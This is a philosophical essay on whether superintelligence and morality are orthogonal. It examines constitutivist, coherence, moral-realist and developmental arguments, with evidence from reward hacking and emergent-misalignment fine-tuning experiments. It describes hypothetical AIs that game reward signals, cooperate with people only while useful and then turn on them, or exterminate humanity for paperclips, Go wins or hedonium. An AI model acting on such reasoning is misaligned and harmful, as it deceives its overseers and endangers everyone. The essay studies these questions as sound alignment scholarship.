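Korsgaard's approach is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. David Enoch objects that this alone doesn't give anyone a reason to follow them. He imagines a "shmagent", a being that lacks whatever the constitutivist thinks agency requires but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. If someone told it that it isn't really acting unless it values humanity, it would reply that it is happy doing whatever it does instead. Enoch thinks the rules of agency don't give anyone a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, just as the rules of chess don't give anyone a reason to play chess rather than a similar game.

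Constitutivists usually reply that nobody can opt out of agency. You can quit a chess game, but if you ask what reason you have to be an agent, you are already acting as one. Not all of Enoch's critics rely on this reply. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) rejects it as an account of where the norm gets its authority, but also argues that philosophers have greatly overestimated the force of Enoch's objection. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agents could have authoritative reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents.

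These replies may succeed in defending constitutivism as a theory of what people ought to do, but the orthogonality thesis concerns whether anyone could build a shmagent that plans brilliantly. The fact that humans can't stop being agents doesn't show that a machine must be one. The machine also wouldn't have to ask for a reason to be an agent, so the constitutivist couldn't reply that asking already makes it one.

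Bostrom avoids the Kantian argument by noting that a machine could be superintelligent in his sense yet lack another faculty that full rationality requires. The essay from Oxford University Press similarly argues that Kantian convergence would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and that a machine could be extremely effective without having any of these.

This means the Kantian theory can be true and still predict nothing about AI. A Kantian may insist that the paperclip maximizer isn't a genuine agent, but it could still kill people. To predict how AI will behave, the Kantian would need to show that no system can plan superbly without the kind of agency that brings moral commitments. Some Kantians argue that the principle of taking the means to your ends rests on principles of respect for others. But that argument is about why the principle has authority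 over us, and a system can choose effective means without recognizing any authority, as a chess program does when it picks good moves.

Bostrom can't use the orthogonality thesis against someone who says that a fully rational being would be good, because his thesis is no longer about full rationality. His argument allows that a machine with the extra faculty might behave morally. His definition also doesn't settle whether that faculty tends to come with general intelligence or appears only when engineers deliberately add it.

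Wright and Sparks (2023) say in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that a machine that finds sophisticated means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent. They want researchers to build machines that respond to good reasons for adopting one end over another. They also criticize the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should try to work out what humans want, since humans sometimes want bad things. Wright and Sparks's research proposal is reasonable, but it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. If designers have to aim for responsiveness to good reasons, they can presumably also build powerful machines without it.

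### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's most famous example of an irrational preference involves a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays or about whether he will be the one in pain. Parfit concludes that some preferences are irrational in themselves. If this man's preference is, then wanting to turn conscious beings into paperclips might be too.

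Bostrom doesn't dispute Parfit's verdict, because the man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Street's version of the case makes this harder to accept. She describes her character Hortense as "a person at war with herself". Hortense books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anesthetic, because she doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She does care once Tuesday arrives, so she will be horrified and cancel unless she plans against it, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will remember every detail of the plan.

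Petersen argues that Hortense fails even by Bostrom's standard, because she seems to change her final goals twice a week, which violates goal-content integrity. But Hortense doesn't decide to change. She knows the change is coming and does her best to stop it from spoiling her plans, as an agent protecting its goals would. She lacks control over her own mind, whereas a machine with her problem might edit itself to stay indifferent on Tuesdays as well.

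Street imagines a stable version of future Tuesday indifference in someone who still feels pain on Tuesdays but is as calm about it as a Buddhist monk, and she thinks such a person could be perfectly coherent. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell replies that this person isn't a fair test, because he may not really be suffering on Tuesdays. Chappell proposes instead a man whose mind works the same way every day and who discounts Tuesday pain simply because it is on a Tuesday. Suppose this man must choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday, during which he will believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on an actual Wednesday. If he is truly indifferent to Tuesday pain, he will choose the intense suffering, which looks as irrational as ever to Chappell.

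Chappell's man is more like the paperclip maximizer than Hortense is. His wants don't conflict, and they don't change when Tuesday arrives. If he is irrational, it is because of what he wants, so Bostrom can agree that he is irrational and still call him intelligent. Hortense's case shows that some strange goals make it hard for an agent to function, but a constant desire for paperclips doesn't create that difficulty.

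### Petersen's argument from coherence

Petersen thinks coherence can lead to morality, and he tries to argue for this from premises Bostrom already accepts. He doesn't rely on Korsgaard, whose claim he considers highly controversial because of Gibbard's Caligula.

1. Nobody can program a goal of any real complexity in full detail.
2. So a superintelligence with such a goal will have to learn what its goal is.
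3. Learning a final goal means making one's goals and beliefs cohere.
4. A coherent agent treats its future selves as partners in the same project.
5. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
6. The connection also runs backward, to the people who made the AI and gave it its purpose.
7. Those people got their goals partly from others, so there is no sharp line between their goals and everyone else's.
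8. To form your own goals by making everyone's goals cohere is, plausibly, just to reason ethically.

Even the goal "maximize paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometers long, or paperclips in a computer simulation. Petersen thinks programmers could settle some of these questions in advance but never all of them. Training the machine with a single reward signal might not help, because a machine rewarded when a camera shows a big pile of paperclips may learn to point the camera at photographs of paperclips. Several signals would be harder to cheat, but the machine would then have to balance them against each other, which Petersen sees as another kind of coherence reasoning.

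Step 3 faces a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If an AI has a standard for improving its final goal, it seems to have had a deeper goal all along, which is the point Häggström made to Lindenfors. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that coherence is a standard with enough content to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. He compares this to Scrooge, who comes to value warmth over money. Even if we say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it involves is hardly different from choosing a new goal.

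That is a good description of how people change, but coherence alone doesn't determine which goal an agent ends up with. Caligula is coherent, and so are many incompatible ways of filling in "maximize paperclips". In the learning system Petersen takes as his model, the AI weighs possible utility functions by how likely each is to be the right one, according to a "value criterion". He admits it is a mystery how engineers could specify that criterion. Whatever they chose would account for much of the effect he attributes to coherence.

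The step from successors back to the AI's makers looks even less secure. An AI that wants paperclips has an obvious reason to care what its successors want, since they will make the paperclips, but it has no such reason to care what its predecessors wanted. A woman can know that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm, and still become a dentist without being incoherent. Petersen could reply that the AI is still finding out what its goal is, and that its makers' intentions are the best evidence. This is true if they built it to do what they meant, but then the good result comes from their design, and an AI designed differently might treat their intentions as irrelevant.

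Petersen also relies heavily on the lack of sharp lines between agents. There is no sharp line between day and night either, but people can tell noon from midnight. He borrows Bostrom's suggestion that we might count software agents by "teleological threads", which are chains of agents that share final values. By that measure, a person who doesn't care about paperclips isn't part of a paperclip maximizer's thread. Petersen says that an AI still learning its goal can't yet tell where its thread ends. At most, this would make the AI considerate until it had learned its goal.

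Petersen considers a mad scientist who builds the AI to take revenge on an old boss. He argues that the AI would see that her goals, too, grew out of other people's, and would go on to take everyone's goals into account. He trusts a superintelligence to be exceptionally good at finding coherence among goals, but that is a different skill from treating people well. People's goals conflict, and an AI could reconcile them in many ways, some of them unfair.

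He also states an exception to his argument. A superintelligence with a simple goal, such as making paperclips to an exact specification, would have nothing to learn. He is a little inclined to think such a superintelligence is impossible, because a goal that takes such a wide range of means to pursue may have to be complex. If it is possible, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". Bostrom thinks simple goals are easier to build than complex ones, so the exception could be the usual case.

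Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%. This is a judgment rather than a calculation, based on his view that each of his claims is plausible but all of them together are much less so. He says he would have given a higher number before reading Bostrom's book. He grants that leaving the opposing view 70% probable is "hardly a triumph", and agrees with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

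## Whether knowing moral truths would change an agent's goals

Korsgaard and Petersen tried to derive morality from what it takes to be an agent at all. Many people have a simpler thought when they first hear about the paperclip machine. If killing everyone is wrong, a superintelligence would find that out, as it would find out the laws of physics, and it would then stop. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

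1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. This is moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are. Häggström calls this moral cognitivism, though philosophers usually use that name for the view that moral judgments express beliefs.
3. Whoever sincerely judges that morality requires an act is thereby motivated to do it. This is moral internalism, and externalists deny it.
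4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) examined moral realism as one of four challenges to the standard theory of AI goals, and found all four far from conclusive. In his later reply to Müller and Cannon, he used the term "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of premises that would force a superintelligence to act morally. His version of the third premise is stronger than ordinary internalism, because knowing what is moral must compel the AI to act, not just give it some motive.

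He returns to the Go-playing superintelligence that plans to kill everyone to improve its chances, and supposes that the true morality is the Ten Commandments. There are several ways the superintelligence could still end up keeping its plan.

- If realism is false, the AI can still see that its plan breaks the Ten Commandments, but this is only a fact about an old list of rules, like the fact that the plan breaks the rules of a golf club.
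- If realism is true but the AI can't discover moral truths, it may never learn that the commandments are binding.
- If it learns this but internalism is false, it can agree that killing everyone is wrong and do it anyway, because it cares about Go and not about right and wrong.
- If moral knowledge motivates only weakly, the AI feels some reluctance, as people do when they decide not to give to charity, but it wants to win more.

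Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, because the universe would have to be so benign that the laws of nature guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter strives for the good. But he doesn't rule it out, so he treats the possibility as a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe, though not to zero.

### Whether a superintelligence would discover moral truths

Bostrom's reply to the realist is that a superb planner might lack some faculty needed to grasp moral truths.

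A realist can answer, much as Müller and Cannon did, that a machine able to reason about nearly everything should also be able to reason about what is worth wanting. Reasoning about means is only one part of general reasoning, and a machine that could not reason about ends would be as strange as one that understood all of physics except black holes. The machine would need calculus to take over the world, and it would surely know that there are no married bachelors. Nobody discovers such truths by observation, and if the machine can grasp them, it can presumably grasp moral truths too. Humans are a precedent, since evolution shaped us to reproduce but also gave us a general ability to reason, which we have used to criticize some of our instincts.

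The realist can add that our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer proves little. We can also imagine someone who denies evolution but reasons perfectly about everything else, and we don't expect a superintelligence to be like that.

The comparison with mathematics is the best part of this case, but mathematical mistakes are easier to expose. A machine with false beliefs about calculus will make bad predictions, while one that treats paperclips as supremely valuable needn't predict anything wrongly, so neither experience nor ordinary training would reveal a mistake. It needn't contradict itself either, if a coherent Caligula is possible. A realist could reply that intelligence includes direct insight into what is valuable, and that we can see that agony is bad without testing any predictions. Perhaps humans do have such insight, but the two sides disagree about whether every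 very capable machine would have it, and realism alone doesn't settle that. Someone can believe, as Parfit did, that some preferences are irrational in themselves, and still expect many brilliant agents to have them.

A machine might fail to grasp moral truths because it lacks feelings, since it may be impossible to understand what is bad about pain without having felt any. The moral realist has three replies. First, a machine capable of taking over the world would probably be conscious. Second, even if it weren't, it might work out that pain is bad. Third, it might try to acquire experiences to learn about them, as people might if visiting aliens described something wonderful that no human had ever felt. This last reply assumes that the machine wants to know what is good, but a paperclip maximizer would want to know only if the answer helped it make paperclips.

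There is some historical evidence that intelligence and moral insight go together. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. But many of them, including Einstein, were Jewish and had urgent personal reasons to oppose him. All of them also had human emotions, which a machine may lack.

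### What metaethicists believe

The premises are at least respectable. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, 65.35% accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 25.88% toward anti-realism. They split more evenly on motivation, with 41.18% for internalism and 44.80% for externalism. The survey had no question about whether people can know moral truths, but Dung says skepticism about this plays only a minor role in current debates.

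Sixty-five percent of metaethicists accept realism and 41% accept internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would accept both. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, and if so, the true share is below 27%. The two percentages alone would allow an overlap of anywhere from roughly 7% to 41%.

Even the correct share would measure opinion, not the probability that the argument is sound. Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. Some hold that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others hold that moral judgments always motivate but that other motives can be stronger.

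Philosophers in general are just as divided as the specialists. The survey's results page, *Moral Motivation*, gives 41.01% for internalism and 39.33% for externalism among all respondents, with 11.69% undecided. In departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, support for internalism fell from about 35% in 2009 to 30% in 2020, while support for externalism rose from about 30% to 33%.

### The amoralist

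Dung argues that the realist argument fails even if the strong form of internalism is true. He starts from the amoralist, a character externalists often use against internalism. One example would be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives wise advice, but feels no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Externalists say that she judges acts to be wrong and doesn't care.

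Strong internalists can't describe the professor that way, but they don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that she isn't sincerely making moral judgments. Perhaps when she calls an act wrong she means only that other people call it wrong, or she doesn't fully have the concept. Either way, she is as clever as before, so internalists who describe her like this haven't predicted what clever people will do.

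Likewise, if strong internalism is true, a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitating doesn't sincerely judge that killing is wrong. Dung says this conclusion is "not comforting."

A realist might object that Dung has changed the example, since the second premise was that a superintelligence would *know* the moral truths, and a machine that makes no sincere moral judgments doesn't know them. But this reply makes the second premise much harder to defend. If knowing that killing is wrong means being able to say correctly which killings are wrong and why, a superintelligence could surely do that, but so can the amoralist. If it means judging sincerely, and sincerity requires motivation, then intelligence no longer guarantees moral knowledge. The argument needs a kind of knowledge that intelligence guarantees and that also motivates,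 and internalism doesn't provide one.

The realist could drop the point about concepts and claim instead that, as a matter of psychology, anyone who really understands suffering will come to care about it. That would help if it were true of every possible mind, but the survey figures on internalism don't support this claim about how minds work.

### Learning morality along with everything else

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton asks whether a system could become generally intelligent without also becoming sensitive to ethics. He suspects that the two abilities develop from a common source. Engineers who added ethics to a finished intelligence as a separate part could remove it without loss, but if the system had learned both together, removing the ethics might seriously damage its ability to solve problems.

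Railton's evidence comes mostly from children. Infants can't check whether a caregiver is reliable before learning from her, so they have to start by trusting people and become more selective later. They also have to learn what other people want, believe and intend in order to predict what will happen around them. These skills soon affect how they treat people. In their second year, children will try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without being promised a reward. At three or four, they will resist an adult's rule that they think is harmful or unfair. Two-year-olds are said to be about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone, but they can also work together on a task and share what they gain. Railton credits this ability to cooperate with much of what humans later achieve.

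Adults also seem to use their general understanding of people when they judge right and wrong. Railton polled his students about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. In one case, you can stop it only by beckoning to a man who will step onto the track and die, and 60% to 70% said you shouldn't. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a sixth man will follow the same gesture onto it and die, and 70% to 90% said you should wave. Students tended to say they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton thinks they were partly asking themselves what kind of person would do such a thing. He calls these classroom polls only suggestive.

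Railton cites research showing that psychopaths, who might seem to be counterexamples, have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He admits that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but says they do well by exploiting communities that more trustworthy people built. He doubts that a population of manipulators could have built one as good at gaining knowledge.

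Dung replies that Railton connects intelligence with moral *ability*, while the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. A superintelligence might be better than any human at answering moral questions and still want only paperclips. It would then have no motive to use its answers, except when they helped it make paperclips.

This reply to Railton is incomplete, because he means more by sensitivity to ethics than giving correct answers. He includes responding appropriately to what one detects, and the infants he describes are disposed to trust and help people. If no system could learn enough to be dangerous without such dispositions, ability and goals would be linked. But a system might have these dispositions only as a means to its other goals. A paperclip maximizer could cooperate for years because it needed people, and stop when it no longer did. It also wouldn't need to build a community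 of inquirers, because it could read what ours has written. Railton's hope that superintelligent machines would see humans as more valuable as partners than "as peons or fodder" depends on how much such machines would still need us.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that no intelligence can do without values, because it could never consider everything it might do. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, and there are 10<sup>2000</sup> ways to fill a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Animals cope by noticing what matters to their survival and ignoring most of the rest, while language models produce plausible continuations of text. Heylighen says that because people wrote the text they learn from, the models absorb human values along with human knowledge. He concludes that there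 is zero probability that a model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production would suggest using human flesh as raw material.

Even if he is right about how language models usually behave, his claim is about which AIs are likely, not which are possible. The same is true of Railton's argument, since he doesn't say that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

Heylighen also argues that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is impossible. He thinks that an AI forced to judge every step by a single goal would again face more options than it could handle, which would make it less intelligent. Chess programs are a counterexample, at least within chess. They have one goal and beat every human without examining 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, because they have good ways of selecting which moves to examine. The real world is far messier, so a paperclip maximizer would need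 a great many such shortcuts. It would need them to identify what matters for making paperclips, which isn't the same as identifying what matters morally.

### Evidence from training

Dung thinks current AI gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, engineers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function (the rule that scores its behavior), even a pointless one, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. Programs that play video games often learn to earn points without playing the game as intended, such as by moving in circles forever, and they do this with great skill.

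This evidence depends on a thin notion of a goal as just a pattern in a system's behavior. Dung also leaves open whether many different reward functions could produce the broad competence of a superintelligence. Perhaps a system can learn to play a boat-racing game with any reward function, but can learn to run a company only with a narrower range of them.

A more recent experiment tested language models, which have broader abilities and were trained on the human texts that Heylighen relies on. Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that developers had already trained to behave well, and trained them further on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling responses to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,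 an open model specialized in programming. It didn't appear when the examples contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

The comparison with educational code suggests that the models learned something about the sort of assistant that would slip flaws into someone's code without a good reason, and that the flaws themselves weren't what mattered. This is a difficulty for Heylighen, because a fairly narrow set of examples overrode much of what the models had absorbed from human writing. But it gives Railton some support. If training on code can change how a model responds to people in general, its skills and apparent values aren't neatly separate.

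The experiment makes it harder to believe that training on a wide range of text is enough to keep an AI behaving well. But it doesn't show that any model acquired a new final goal. A realist can also say that these models understood too little for moral truth to motivate them, and no experiment on a weaker system can refute that.

### If the argument succeeded

If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, whether people would be safe depends on what morality requires. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is a form of utilitarianism on which the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence that obeyed it would convert the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all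 die.

Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, also considers a bleaker case in which every conscious being experiences more suffering than pleasure and evolution has deluded us about how happy we are. The best achievable total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, so the AI would try to exterminate all conscious life.

Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI leaves the Milky Way to us and turns the other hundred billion or so galaxies into hedonium. He says that someone could prefer this and still place great weight on morality. Häggström objects that the other galaxies would be the same either way, so only the Milky Way matters to the choice. Saving it might mean 10<sup>24</sup> thriving beings instead of 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones, which by the standard of this morality would be far worse than any crime in history. He admits that he shares Bostrom's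 preference. The compromise would be available only if the Tall Order were at least partly false, so that people could choose the AI's values, since an AI that had to obey the true morality wouldn't spare a galaxy because we asked it to. Dung thinks that if our extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it.

Häggström pictures goals as drifting during reflection and settling at stable points. The Tall Order is also one extreme of this picture. If it is true, the only stable point is the goal that morality prescribes, or perhaps there are several if morality is indifferent between them. The orthogonality thesis is the other extreme, where he says almost any goal could be a stable point. Strictly, that requires goal-content integrity as well as orthogonality.

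In the middle case, with a limited number of stable points, designers would need to know which points were good for people and start the AI close enough to one of those, but they wouldn't need to specify the perfect goal. There may also be no stable points, in which case a reflective AI's goal would never stop changing.
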